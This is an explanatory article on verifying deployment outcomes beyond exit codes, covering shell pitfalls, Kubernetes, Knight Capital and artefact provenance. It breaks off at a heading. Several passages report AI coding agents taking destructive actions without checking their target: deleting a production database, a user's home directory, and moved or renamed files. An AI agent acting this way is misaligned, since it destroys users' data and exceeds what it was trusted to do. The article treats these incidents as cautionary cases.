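# Outcome verification for automated deployments and AI agent actions: why exit code zero is not enough

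## What an exit status says and what it leaves open

Outcome verification means checking the state of a system after an action instead of relying on the action's report. Engineers need it for automated software deployments, where one program starts another and often nobody watches the result. They also need it for AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, such as sending a message or updating a database, and then reports to a person. The simplest report is the exit status, a small integer that a program returns when it ends.

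A deployment puts a particular version of some software into the environment where it has to run, meaning a particular set of machines, accounts, data and network rules. The artefact is the thing deployed, such as a container image (a program packaged with everything it needs), a configuration file, a model or a safety filter. Many teams keep a staging environment for rehearsal and a production environment for real users. They tend to automate deployment with a pipeline, a series of commands that builds the artefact from source code, tests it, uploads it and starts it. The pipeline normally moves on to the next command only if the previous one signalled no error.

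### Who decides what zero means

When a program ends, it returns a number between 0 and 255 to its parent process, the program that started it. GNU, the free-software project behind many basic Linux tools, explains in its manual for C programmers that the exiting process supplies this number itself. Nobody checks the work first. By convention, zero means that the program signalled no error. GNU's *Exit Status*, a page of the manual for Bash (a shell, or program that reads and runs typed commands), explains that zero marks success because one value is enough for it, while failure comes in many kinds that deserve different numbers. A few of those numbers come from the shell and not from the program. For example, Bash returns 127 for a command it cannot find and 126 for one it finds but cannot execute.

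The Bash manual says that a command with a zero status has succeeded "for the shell's purposes". The shell receives no other information about what the command did. The program's author decides when to return zero, and POSIX, the standard for Unix-like systems, gives the author considerable discretion. The Open Group (2024), which publishes the standard, writes that utilities "usually" return zero for successful completion and leaves the exact values to each utility's description. Where a description lists zero as "Successful completion", the standard now takes the phrase by default to mean that the utility completed all the actions it has to perform.

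That default is recent. In 2021, Clare pointed out in *clarify what "successful completion" means in EXIT STATUS* that some utilities perform more than one action and that the standard left it unclear whether every action had to succeed. The maintainers accepted the clarification, along with different wording for make, a program that runs a list of build commands. If the user or the build file tells make to ignore failures, it can exit with zero even though some commands failed.

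Other programs depart further from the convention. Robocopy, a file-copying tool for Windows, returns 0 when it copied nothing because the files were already at the destination, and 1 when it copied every file successfully. According to Microsoft, only values of 8 and above mean that something failed. A pipeline that treats every nonzero status as a failure will therefore stop after a successful copy. GNU's *Exit status*, from the manual for its basic command-line programs, lists fourteen exceptions to the usual convention, a few of which give 0 and 1 other meanings. GNU also warns that an exit status holds only eight bits, so a program that tried to return its error count would report 0 for 256 errors. The Open Group specifies a status of zero for any list of commands that a shell starts in the background, because the shell does not wait for them to finish.

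Pipeline services convert the exit code into a pass or fail status. *Setting exit codes for actions* describes how GitHub, which hosts source code and runs pipelines for it, uses the code to set the status of a check. If the code is zero, the check shows success and the tasks that depend on it can begin. If it is any other value, GitHub shows failure, cancels the actions running at the same time and skips the later ones. A success status set this way contains no more information than the exit code of zero.

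### Five claims in one green mark

Someone who sees a green pipeline will usually conclude that the new version is out and working. That conclusion merges five claims:

1. The command ended without signalling an error.
2. The artefact is the intended one.
3. It is in the intended environment.
4. It is on every instance, that is, every running copy of the software.
5. It behaves as intended.

A zero status supports the first claim directly. It supports the others only to the extent that the program tests them and returns a nonzero status when a test fails. One deployment tool might wait until every instance reports the new version before it exits, which would make its zero fair evidence for the fourth claim. Another might exit as soon as a server has accepted the upload. Both zeros look the same in the log, and an operator can tell what each one means only by reading the tool's documentation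 or source code.

The second and fifth claims are harder for any tool to test because they refer to what somebody intended. A deployment command's only evidence of that intent is the arguments and files its user gives it. If those are wrong, the command can work as designed and still deploy the wrong thing.

### Three agents from the wrong revision

*The deployment succeeded, but I deployed the wrong agent* (El Bruno, 2026), published on 31 August 2026, describes that mistake. The developer had deployed three sample AI agents, written in C#, Go and C++, to Microsoft Foundry, a platform for running such agents. Each agent's source code instructed it to identify itself by its language. The deployment was marked successful, the platform listed the agents as active, and the logs showed no authentication failures, crashes or model errors. But when the developer asked the C# agent who it was, it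 answered that it was ChatGPT, an assistant created by OpenAI. The other two gave similarly generic answers.

The first suspicion was that a compiler or container service had supplied an old copy of the program from a stale cache. The evidence seemed to fit. The source files on the developer's machine contained the right instructions, the fault came back in a new session, and the deployed C# build contained an older prompt, "You are a friendly assistant." The older prompt established that the deployed build was old but didn't explain why.

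The explanation was in the reflog, the local log in which the version-control system Git records which revision of the code a working copy was on and when. The developer had deployed the Go agent at 11:30, the C++ agent at 11:52 and the C# agent at 11:54, all from a feature branch, a line of development separate from the main branch. At 12:04, the developer switched to the main branch and pulled its latest changes, which included the language-specific instructions. The files that had looked reassuring during the investigation had therefore reached the machine ten minutes after the last deployment, and Foundry was correctly running what it had received.

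Redeploying all three agents from the main branch fixed the problem. When asked the same question in a fresh session, each agent named its own language. El Bruno distinguishes a successful build, which shows that a revision compiles, from a successful deployment, which shows that some packaged bytes can run. Neither shows whether the running agent is the one the developer meant to release.

This is a single first-hand account of sample programs, not a production service, and its author notes that AI tools helped write it. It does not show how often such mistakes happen, but the same mistake can happen with any tool that packages whatever is in the current directory. The error was also found partly by luck, because the two revisions happened to answer "Who are you?" differently. If the missing change had concerned, say, the size of refund an agent may approve, all three could have given their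 correct names and still been the wrong version.

### Response and effect

Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, supply a compact notation for this gap, which they devised for an experiment on when agents should retry a call. An action *a* takes the world from a state S to a state S′. The caller does not see S′. The caller sees a response *r*, which might be an exit status, an error message or a line of text. A postcondition C is a statement about the state that must be true afterwards, and its value is 1 if it holds and 0 if it does not. The definition of success then leaves *r* out entirely:

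*a* succeeded if and only if C(S′) = 1.

One of their tasks is to record an invoice in a table. Its postcondition has three parts, joined by ∧ for "and":

C(S′) = [the row exists] ∧ [its invoice number is the requested one] ∧ [its amount is the requested one]

A check that looked only for the row would accept a row with the wrong amount. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues add that a system cannot infer C from the call alone. Someone who knows the task has to write C down, which takes engineering effort for every new kind of task.

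For a deployment, the last four of the five claims make up the postcondition:

C(S′) = [intended artefact] ∧ [intended environment] ∧ [every instance] ∧ [intended behaviour]

The first claim, that the command signalled no error, is a statement about *r* and has no place in the formula.

The distinction would matter less if *r* always described the change from S to S′ faithfully. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues call a tool with that property atomic, and they argue that many real tools lack it because the effect and the response travel by different channels. A server may carry out a request and the network may then lose the reply, so the caller sees a timeout for an action that worked. Conversely, a server may complete only some parts of a request but still return a success code. A request that was valid when the caller last checked the state can also fail because another process has since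 changed that state.

The natural remedy is to read the state back, but the result can be out of date. Many online databases keep several copies of their data, which take a while to agree, so a read immediately after a write may return the old state S when the true state is already S′. For this reason, Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues use three verdicts for their checks, which amount to met, not met and unknown.

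A faithful response would not have closed the gap in the wrong-revision case, because the green status was already accurate. The deployment command was only meant to get the packaged code onto the platform and running, and it had done so. In effect, every program that returns zero has tested its author's postcondition. The developer's postcondition was stricter because it also required the running agents to come from the main branch. Better networks and more reliable tools bring *r* closer to S′ without narrowing the gap between the tool author's idea of success and the operator's.

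### The end-to-end argument

Designers of computer networks worked through a version of this problem more than forty years ago. In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) argued that even a well-built network cannot completely and correctly implement some functions without the knowledge and help of the application at the two ends of the connection.

Their main example is a careful file transfer. A program on computer A reads a file from disk and passes it to the network, which carries it in packets to computer B, where a second program writes it to B's disk. The transfer can go wrong at every stage. A's disk may return bad data, or the software on either machine may copy data incorrectly between buffers. A processor or its memory may have a transient fault. The network may lose, alter or duplicate packets, and either computer may crash partway through.

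One response is to reinforce each step with duplicate copies, timeouts and retries. Saltzer and colleagues thought this wasteful, and partly beyond the application programmer's control, since it would require correct code in components that other people wrote. They proposed a check at the end instead, using a checksum, a short number computed from the file's contents and stored with the original. After the transfer, the program on B reads the new copy back from its own disk, computes the checksum again and sends it to A. The transfer program declares the transfer complete only if the two values agree; otherwise it can start again from the beginning. Reading the copy back is essential because receiving the right packets and asking the disk to write them don't guarantee that the stored file is correct.

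A perfectly reliable network would remove only one of the five threats, and the program would still need its final check for the other four. There would be fewer retries, but the network's reliability would not change whether the finished file is correct, because the final check already establishes that.

A network at M.I.T. verified packets with a checksum on every hop between gateways, the machines that join local networks together. Application programmers knew this and assumed transmission was reliable, but nothing protected the data while it was inside a gateway. One gateway developed a fault that swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes. Many source files of an operating system passed through it repeatedly, and some were corrupted even though every hop had passed its checksum. Their owners ended up comparing the files by hand with old printed listings.

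Saltzer and colleagues apply the same reasoning to acknowledgements. The ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, returned a message to the sender whenever it delivered a packet to the destination computer. This message was of little use to applications, which needed to know whether the other computer had acted on the request. Only the target application could supply that acknowledgement, in the form of "I did it" or "I didn't". If a deployment command exits with zero once a server has accepted an upload, that exit code is much like the ARPANET's delivery message.

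Intermediate checks are still useful, and the paper justifies them on performance grounds. If a network loses one message in a hundred and a program verifies only the complete file, a file of 100 messages arrives whole about 37 per cent of the time, and a file of 500 messages less than 1 per cent. The program would have to retry large files many times. Making the network more reliable is then worthwhile, though it doesn't have to be perfect, and the right amount of effort depends on the performance gained. Early checks help deployment pipelines in the same way. Stopping a release at a compiler error in the first minute saves the time and computing resources that would be used to reach a failed check at the end, but the final check is still needed to confirm that the right software is running.

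Saltzer and colleagues also call their argument a guideline rather than an absolute rule, because applying it depends on identifying the ends correctly. In a live telephone call, the ends are two people who can ask each other to repeat a word, so delaying the conversation to recover every damaged packet makes the call worse. Someone listening to a recorded voice message can't ask for a repeat, so accuracy is worth some delay.

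Anyone checking a deployment has to choose its two ends with the same care. The file-transfer check compares B's copy with the file on A, so it passes even if A held the wrong file. Comparing digests (cryptographic hashes of an artefact's bytes) would likewise show that the code Foundry was running matched the code that left the developer's machine at 11:54, even though that machine did not yet have the revision on the main branch. The two ends of that deployment were the main-branch revision and the answer that an agent gave to a user.

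## How a command can exit zero and still have failed

Deploying from the wrong branch is only one way a failed deployment can return zero. A script can discard an error, and a server can accept a request that it never finishes. A command can miss one machine out of eight, change the wrong cluster, or find nothing to do. Sometimes every command in a series works as documented and the series still destroys data. Each of these failures needs a different check. The commands below use invented file and service names.

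### Errors that the shell discards

Shell users often join programs so that the output of one becomes the input of the next. This line makes a compressed backup of a database:

```
pg_dump shop | gzip > shop.sql.gz
```

A backup command can pipe the output of `pg_dump`, which reads the database, into `gzip`, which compresses it. If `pg_dump` can't log in, it prints an error, produces no data and returns 1. `gzip` accepts empty input, so it still returns 0. By default, Bash gives a pipeline the exit status of its last program, so the whole command returns 0 and leaves a valid compressed file with no database in it. If yesterday's backup had the same name, it is gone, because the shell empties the output file before either program does any work.

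`set -o pipefail` makes Bash return the status of the rightmost program that failed, or 0 if none did. This changes only the reported status, so the empty backup is still there. It can also report a failure when the command worked. In `sort names.txt | head -n 1`, `head` exits after printing one line, and if the file is long, the system kills `sort` for writing to a program that has exited. With pipefail on, the line then returns 141, although it printed the right name.

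Some scripts discard errors on purpose:

```
docker stop shop || true
```

The shell runs the command after `||` only if the one before it fails, and `true` does nothing except return 0. Whoever wrote the line was probably thinking of a new server, where there is no container called `shop` to stop and the failure is harmless. But the line also returns 0 when the user lacks permission to control Docker, the program that runs the containers, which leaves the old container running. It would be safer to test whether the container exists and let any other failure return a nonzero code.

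Wrapper scripts can hide errors. A shell script normally returns the status of its last command, so a script that ends with `echo "Deployment finished"` returns 0 if the `echo` succeeds, even when an earlier command failed. The web client `curl` also returns 0 when a server responds with an error page, unless the caller adds `--fail`.

Many authors start their scripts with `set -e`, which makes the shell exit as soon as a command fails. The shell suspends the rule in several places, however, including any command that an `if` tests, and the suspension reaches inside functions:

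```
set -e
deploy() {
  cp -r build/. /srv/shop/
  systemctl restart shop
}
if deploy; then echo "Deployed"; fi
```

Suppose the disk fills up and `cp` fails halfway. Because `if` is testing `deploy`, the shell ignores `set -e` throughout the function. It then runs the restart, which succeeds, and prints "Deployed". The service is now running a mixture of old and new files. If the script had called `deploy` on its own line, it would have stopped at the failed copy.

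A program can also exit with zero after another program in the same deployment step has failed. In June 2018, Mounce asked on the support forum of Octopus Deploy, a deployment tool, why a step had passed when its script returned 1 (*Failed package step doesn't fail*). The step was installing a web application on Windows and could not replace `release-notes.json` because another process had the file open. The log shows five retries and then an error, and records that `cmd.exe`, one of the programs in the step, exited with 0x1, which is 1 in hexadecimal. A few lines later, PowerShell, the shell running the step, exits with 0, and Octopus logs the deployment as successful.

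Lawrence Wilson, who answered for Octopus, first suggested a setting that makes PowerShell stop at errors it would otherwise ignore, but Mounce already had it on. Wilson then reproduced the fault: a batch script that ended with `exit 0x1` let the step continue, while the same script with `exit 1` failed as it should. He gave no cause in the thread, and Octopus may behave differently now, since the case is from 2018. The log also lists the copying of the application's version file without an error. If that copy worked, anyone who checked the deployment by reading the version number would have seen the new one.

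### Requests that a server has accepted but not carried out

Kubernetes is a system that runs containers on a group of machines, called a cluster. An operator writes a file describing what should be running, perhaps four copies of the image `shop:2.5`, and sends it to the cluster:

```
kubectl apply -f shop.yaml
```

`kubectl` prints `deployment.apps/shop configured` and returns 0 after the cluster has checked the form of the description and stored it. After `kubectl` exits, programs called controllers compare the stored description with what is running and start or stop containers until the two match.

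If nobody ever built `shop:2.5`, the cluster still stores the description, because it doesn't look for the image at that stage. The new containers can't start, but with the default settings for replacing containers gradually, at least three of the four old copies keep serving customers. The site works and nobody complains, so the old version can stay in place for days while the pipeline shows the deployment as successful.

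A second command waits for the controllers:

```
kubectl rollout status deployment/shop --timeout=5m
```

The command returns 0 only when the cluster has replaced every copy and marked the new ones as available. With the missing image, it would time out after five minutes and return an error. A zero is therefore fair evidence that every copy is using the new description, provided the command ran against the right cluster.

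The zero exit code is weaker evidence for the rest of the postcondition. The command doesn't test whether `shop:2.5` contains the code the operator meant to release. "Available" depends on a readiness probe, which is a test the operator defines, such as a request to a status page. If the operator hasn't defined one, Kubernetes treats a container as ready once it is running. A shop with a broken checkout can pass with or without a probe, and some faults only appear after a health check has passed.

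Web services make the same distinction with the status code 202:

```
POST /deployments
202 Accepted
```

The HTTP standard deliberately gives status code 202 (Accepted) a weak meaning. The server has accepted the request for processing but has not finished it and may never act on it. HTTP has no way to send a second status code later for the same request, so a well-designed service includes a URL for checking progress. `curl --fail` still exits zero on a 202, because it treats only codes of 400 and above as errors. The script has to poll the progress URL until the service reports an end state. If the script's time limit runs out first, the outcome is unknown.

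### Deployments that reach only some machines

A simple way to update several servers is to copy the program to each in turn:

```
for server in $(cat servers.txt); do
  scp shop.jar "$server":/srv/shop/
done
```

The loop returns the exit status of its last copy. If only the third of eight copies fails, the loop returns 0 with seven servers updated. Adding `set -e` would stop the script at the third server with an error and leave the remaining five on the old version. With or without `set -e`, the script can't detect a server missing from `servers.txt`, because it never tries to copy to that server.

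Knight Capital Americas, a US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million after a deployment that missed one server, according to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

The program, an order router called SMARS, took in a customer's "parent" order and sent one or more smaller "child" orders to exchanges and other trading venues. Knight was changing SMARS for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors that would begin on 1 August 2012. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. The function originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped once it had filled the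 parent order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of SMARS and did not test whether Power Peg would still stop.

Starting on 27 July 2012, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time. A technician did not copy it to one of the eight servers. No second technician reviewed the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a review. The order does not describe any command that failed.

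The omission caused damage when orders carrying the flag arrived on 1 August. Seven servers handled them correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter, so it kept sending child orders regardless of how many shares it had already traded. From 212 parent orders, SMARS made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, totalling more than 397 million shares, in about 45 minutes.

Knight did receive a signal before the market opened at 9:30. Starting at about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 e-mails that named SMARS and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them as they came in.

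Knight's attempt to repair the fault made it worse. While the system was still trading, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and new orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too. This rollback restored the earlier version of the software as intended, but that version was safe only as long as no order used the flag, and on 1 August orders were using it.

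The SEC concluded that a written procedure for a simple double-check could have identified the missed server and averted the losses. That seems right if the second technician looks at the servers themselves, because a list of completed copies would have shown only seven successes. The check has to start from a separate list of every machine that can send orders to the market, and verify what software each one is running. The SEC also noted that Knight had no control comparing the orders that left SMARS with those that entered it. Such a comparison would have detected the runaway trading whatever its cause, but only after it had begun.

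### Commands that change the wrong thing or nothing

The command `kubectl apply -f shop.yaml` doesn't name a cluster, so `kubectl` uses the current context, a default that the operator or a script may have set hours earlier in another window. If the operator means to update staging but the default is production, the command changes production, prints `deployment.apps/shop configured` and exits zero, just as it would on staging. Command-line tools for cloud services often have a similar default, called a profile, which selects the account. Operators can avoid relying on these defaults by naming the target in each command, as in `kubectl --context=staging apply -f shop.yaml`. Credentials can also select the target, as they did when a coding agent working on a staging problem deleted the production database of PocketOS, a software company, in April 2026.

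Variables carry the same risk. In July 2026 Willison (2026) quoted Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI on a handful of reports that the model GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted users' files while working in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Most commonly, the user had given Codex full access to the machine without a sandbox, an enclosure that limits what a program can touch. The model tried to redefine `HOME`, the variable that holds the location of the user's personal files, so that it would point to a temporary directory. It then deleted `HOME` itself by mistake. Two lines are enough to show how this could happen:

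```
export HOME=$(mktemp -d)
rm -rf "$HOME"
```

When these lines run in one shell, they create an empty temporary directory and delete it. If an agent runs each line in a fresh shell, the second shell starts with the original value of `HOME`, and the same command deletes the user's files. The command returns 0 in both cases. Sottiaux's statement doesn't go into this much detail, so this is one possible explanation and not a finding about Codex.

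A command can also succeed because it has nothing to do. Suppose `shop.yaml` specifies the image `shop:stable`. `stable` is a tag, a label that the build system can move from one image to another. A developer builds a new version, the build system moves `stable` to it, and the pipeline runs `kubectl apply` again. The file hasn't changed, so the command prints `deployment.apps/shop unchanged` and returns 0, and the cluster keeps running the old image. `kubectl rollout status` also reports success, because the previous rollout finished, perhaps weeks ago.

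*Deploy Verification*, an unsigned guide for developers who use AI coding assistants, lists other ways a deployment can end up running old code. Many teams configure their build service to run only when certain folders change, so a change elsewhere produces no new image. There is also no new image if the build fails, or if the developer or the assistant saves the change locally and never uploads it. In all these cases the tag still points to the last good image, and the deployment fetches it without an error.

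A container can also run old files even when its image is new. Docker can place a directory from the host machine over a directory inside the container, which is called a bind mount. The container then runs the host's copy of the code instead of the new code in the image. Similarly, a storage volume that an earlier deployment filled can supply old web pages. These cases are hard to detect because the image is the right one, so its digest matches and a version number stored in it is also new.

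The guide gives no figures for how often any of this happens. Its claim that Docker Compose, a tool for starting groups of containers, keeps an old container even after the operator has downloaded a new image may be wrong, because Compose is designed to replace a container whose image has changed. The old container more likely stays because nobody downloaded the new image. For most tags, Compose uses a copy already on the machine without checking whether the tag now points to a different image.

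### Valid steps that destroy data

Moving files one at a time into an archive folder looks safe:

```
for f in *.txt; do mv "$f" ../archive; done
```

On Linux, `mv` both moves and renames files. If a loop runs `mv` on forty files, one at a time, with `../archive` as the destination, the result depends on whether that directory exists. If it does, each file goes into it. If nothing exists at that path, the first `mv` renames the first file to `archive`, and each later `mv` replaces it with the next file. All forty moves succeed and the loop returns 0, but only the fortieth file is left, under the name `archive`. With a trailing slash on the destination, `../archive/`, every move would have failed with an error.

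Many accounts give this explanation for a July 2025 incident involving Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. Anuraag Gupta, a product manager trying out the tool, asked it to rename the folder it was working in and move the contents into a new one called "anuraag_xyz project". According to a news report that the AI Incident Database reproduces, the agent correctly noted that it could not rename the folder it was in and proposed creating the new folder first, then moving the files. It ran `mkdir` to create the folder, treated that as a success and began to move files. Slashdot reports that Gupta then looked for the new folder on his desktop and couldn't find it, and that after several searches the agent told him the files were gone.

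Gupta's explanation is not settled. He wrote that he had "almost zero knowledge" of how the Windows command works and that an AI tool had helped him with the analysis. The claim that `mkdir` failed is itself based on a message in which the agent called the failure likely. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* summarises the explanation with some caution: the tool "allegedly" proceeded as if the directory existed, and the moves overwrote all but one file. *AI Agent Production Disasters*, an unsigned summary of such cases, presents the same mechanism as settled.

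Programmers on the forum Hacker News raised several objections, in a thread that frontpage reproduces. The agent had run `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"`, a single command for all the files. One commenter said that Windows refuses such a command when the destination is missing, with the message "Cannot move multiple files to a single file". Another claimed that Windows creates the missing directory. In either case, the files should have survived. A third pointed out that if Gupta's explanation were right, one file would remain with the name of the intended folder, but the listing of his desktop showed no such file.

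The documentation is inconclusive. The built-in help text for `move`, which a user posted on the programmers' site CodeProject, allows a new file name in the destination only when the command moves a single file. That favours the first objection. Microsoft documents that `move` asks before it overwrites a file, except when it runs from a batch script, and an agent may well run its commands that way. The sources agree that Gupta could not find his files and that the agent kept moving them without confirming that the folder existed, but where the files went is still unexplained.

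The destination was outside the agent's project folder, and the agent also wrote that it could not search there. If that was true, it was sending files to a place it could not read, and none of its own checks could have found them.

*Agent bulk rename destroyed 883 files (bash regex in zsh)*, a report on the forum of the code editor Cursor, describes a similar loss with a clearer cause. The user says Cursor's built-in agent wrote a loop to rename 883 image files. The loop built the new names from a variable that Bash fills in automatically, but it ran in zsh, a different shell that leaves that variable empty by default. Every file therefore received the same name, and only the last one survived. This is one user's account, but it fits how the two shells behave. The user suggests confirming beforehand that all the new names are different and counting the files before and after. These safeguards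 would also have worked on the loop of forty text files.

### Errors reported for actions that worked

A status can be wrong in the other direction too. This request asks a payment service for a refund and waits ten seconds for the answer:

```
curl --fail --max-time 10 -d "order=1182&amount=40" https://pay.example.com/refunds
```

If the service records the refund in nine seconds and its reply takes another two, `curl` gives up and returns 28, its code for a timeout, even though the customer has the money. This is the lost reply that Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues described. It is dangerous mainly because of how people and programs respond to the error. A plain retry may pay the customer twice, so retries need their own protection against duplicate payments.

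Looking up the order usually shows whether the refund went through, but not always immediately. If the lookup finds a refund, the action worked. If it finds none, the service may still be processing the request, so the outcome is unknown until enough time has passed to rule that out. The same applies to `kubectl rollout status` with a time limit. If the command times out after five minutes, the cluster continues the rollout, which may finish a minute later. A pipeline that records the timeout as a failure and starts a rollback could remove a version that was about to work.

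The table sets out the signal, the state and the deciding observation for each mechanism.

| Mechanism | Signal seen | True state | Observation that tells them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost error | The backup line returns 0 | A valid compressed file with no database in it | Restore the backup to a spare database and look for the expected records |
| Accepted but not done | `configured` and 0, or HTTP 202 | The old version is still serving and the new containers can't start | Wait for the rollout or job to end, then read the version from the running copies |
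| Partly done | No error, because nobody attempted the missing copy | One server of eight has the old code | Read the version on every server, using a list that the deployment did not supply |
| Wrong target | 0 and the usual message | Production has changed and staging has not | Read the name of the cluster or account, then the state of both environments |
| Nothing changed | `unchanged` and 0, or a successful rollout status | Old code is running under a tag that has moved, or from a mounted directory | Compare the running image's digest with the new build's, and inspect any mounted files |
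| Destructive sequence | 0 from every move | One file remains and the others are gone | Confirm that the destination is a directory before moving, and compare file counts afterwards |
| Effect without a reply | A timeout, such as `curl` status 28 | The refund exists | Look up the refund by order number, and look again later if there is none |

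## Checking that the right artefact reached the right environment

Checking the version on a server is useful only if you know which version should be there, so operators should write down what they expect before they act. People who wait until afterwards tend to compare the result with whatever is at hand, as the developer who deployed from the wrong branch did.

A record for updating a web shop might look like this, with the long hashes cut short:

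```
approved revision   4f2c9e1b...  (merge commit on main)
artefact digest     sha256:9c1e07...
environment         account 111122223333, cluster 7b0d52c4...
instances           8, from the cloud provider's list
deadline            14:30
must not change     staging; refund limit of 50; existing orders
```

The approved revision is a full Git hash rather than a branch name, because a branch can move between the review and the build. The digest identifies the bytes of the built image. If the image hasn't been built yet, the operator adds the digest between the build and the deployment. The environment line holds identifiers that the operator can read from the target itself. Until the deadline, a mismatch may count as "not finished yet". The last line is for the refund limit and the number of orders. The operator notes both before the deployment and reads them again at the end, because a deployment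 can reach its target and still damage something else.

These values must come from a source other than the deployment command. Suppose a script looks up the digest of `shop:stable`, deploys `shop:stable` and then confirms that the running digest matches the one it looked up. The check passes even if the tag pointed to last month's build. When an AI agent deploys, a person or a separate program should record these values, since an agent that has picked the wrong cluster will probably record the wrong cluster too.

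### From the approved revision to the running code

A Git hash identifies one exact state of the source code. If the code-review service shows an approval for that hash, the operator knows that somebody accepted that version and not an earlier draft. The approval doesn't show that the reviewer noticed every fault. It also doesn't cover changes that exist only on one developer's machine, and a tool that packages the current directory will include those changes.

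A provenance attestation is a signed record of which source revision and build process produced an artefact. The usual format comes from SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an open specification for securing software builds. An attestation in this format contains the artefact's digest, the identity of the build service, and the build parameters, including the source repository. To verify it, the operator checks that the signature belongs to a build service they trust, that the digest in the attestation matches the image's digest, and that the repository and revision are the approved ones.

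How much the attestation proves depends on who could have forged it. At SLSA's first build level, an attestation only has to exist, which helps against mistakes but not against an attacker. At the second level, a hosted build service signs it. At the third, the service also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from the commands a build runs, so a malicious build script can't write its own attestation.

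Many build services sign through Sigstore, an open-source project that issues short-lived certificates tied to the identity of the signer. Its command-line tool, Cosign, can verify an attestation:

```
cosign verify-attestation --type slsaprovenance1 \
  --certificate-identity="$BUILD_WORKFLOW" \
  --certificate-oidc-issuer="$ISSUER" \
  registry.example.com/shop@sha256:9c1e07...
```

If this returns zero, a signed attestation exists for that digest and the signer had the expected identity. The command doesn't check that the image was built from the revision the operator approved, so last month's image from the same build workflow would also pass. To check the revision, the operator has to either give Cosign a policy to apply to the attestation's contents, or decode the attestation and compare its source revision with the record.

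The digest then connects the attestation to the image in the registry, the server from which machines download images. A matching digest shows that the bytes are the same, but they may still be the wrong bytes, as in the wrong-revision case. Ruling that out requires both the attestation, which links the digest to a revision, and the approval, which links that revision to what somebody wanted.

The last link is the digest of what each instance is running. On Kubernetes, the operator can list it for every copy of the shop (a pod is the unit in which Kubernetes runs containers):

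```
kubectl --context=shop-prod get pods -l app=shop -o \
  custom-columns=POD:.metadata.name,IMAGE:.status.containerStatuses[*].imageID
```

This command reads `status` because Kubernetes keeps the observed image there and the requested image under `spec`. A script that reads the image name from `spec` only gets back the requested image, which matches the record even when the new container never started.

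A matching value under `status` is good evidence that the container started from the intended image. It doesn't cover anything that reached the program by another route, such as environment variables, configuration files or mounted directories. Each needs its own line in the record. For a deployed language model, the record would include the model's weights, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) and any safety filter settings.

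### Why a tag is weak evidence

Even a version tag such as `2.5` can be moved to a different image, so two machines running `shop:2.5` may have different code if one downloaded the image before the move and the other after.

Git tags have the same weakness, and an attacker exploited it in March 2025. Thousands of GitHub projects used `tj-actions/changed-files`, a ready-made pipeline step that lists the files in a change, and most referred to it by a version tag. The attacker moved existing tags to a malicious revision, and pipelines that named those tags ran the new code the next time they started, although nobody had edited the pipelines. The code copied passwords and access tokens from the build machine's memory into the build log, which anyone could read on a public project.

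Pipelines that had pinned the step to a full Git hash before the attack kept running the old revision. A team that looked up a tag's current hash during the attack and pinned its pipeline to it would have locked in the malicious revision.

The Kubernetes documentation recommends digests for the same reason. An image name can include both a tag and a digest, as in `shop:2.5@sha256:9c1e07...`, and Kubernetes uses only the digest when it downloads the image. People can still read the version number, but moving the tag doesn't change which image Kubernetes downloads.

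Digests have a trap of their own. Many images exist in several builds, one for each type of processor, and the registry ties them together with an index, a short file that lists them. The index has its own digest:

```
index           sha256:9c1e07...
  linux/amd64   sha256:52ab3f...
  linux/arm64   sha256:e07d18...
```

A pipeline might record the digest of the index while a server with an Intel processor reports the digest of the `amd64` image, so the two values differ even though the deployment is correct. Which digest a server reports depends on its container software and how it downloaded the image. Images for a single processor type can also have an index, because some build tools use one to attach the attestation.

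The command `docker buildx imagetools inspect` prints the whole list of digests, which the operator can put in the record. On an Intel server, the operator can then accept either the index digest or the `amd64` digest and treat the `arm64` digest as an error. Setting this up before the first release is worthwhile, because people will soon turn off a check that raises an alarm on every healthy deployment.

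### Identifying the environment from the target

A correct image can still go to the wrong environment. Naming the target in each command, as in `--context=staging`, protects against a forgotten default, but `staging` is only a label in a file on the operator's machine, and its entry could contain the production cluster's address.

It is safer to read an identifier from the target and compare it with the record. Amazon's cloud service returns the account number behind the current credentials in response to `aws sts get-caller-identity`. Kubernetes has no built-in cluster identifier, but every cluster has a namespace (a named group of resources) called `kube-system`, and operators often use its unique ID instead:

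```
want="7b0d52c4-..."
got=$(kubectl --context=shop-prod get namespace kube-system \
      -o jsonpath='{.metadata.uid}')
if [ -z "$got" ] || [ "$got" != "$want" ]; then
  echo "Wrong or unidentified cluster"; exit 1
fi
kubectl --context=shop-prod apply -f shop.yaml
```

The script stops if it gets no identifier, because without one it can't confirm which cluster it would change. Both `kubectl` commands name the same context. If the second one relied on the default, the script might identify one cluster and then change another.

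If a system has no usable identifier, the operator can add one, such as a single-row database table containing the word `staging`. Backups include this marker, so if somebody restores a staging backup into production, checks will identify production as staging until someone corrects the row. The restore procedure therefore has to rewrite the marker, and cloning a machine requires the same change to its identifier.

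An identifier can also be too coarse. The coding agent that destroyed PocketOS's production database had assumed that deleting a storage volume would affect only staging. The company's founder later said the data had been recovered.

The agent needed to look up the volume, find every service and environment that used it, and stop unless only staging used it. Checking the account number might not have helped, because one account can contain both staging and production. PocketOS could also have protected its data with a credential that could not change production. The agent's assumption would still have been wrong, but the cloud service would have refused the request.

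The operator should identify the target again after the change. Credentials and defaults can change while a long script is running, particularly if several people or agents share a machine. The second check should include the environments that should not have changed. If production's version changed during a staging deployment, the command probably went to production, and checking only staging might not reveal the mistake.

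### Testing what must be absent

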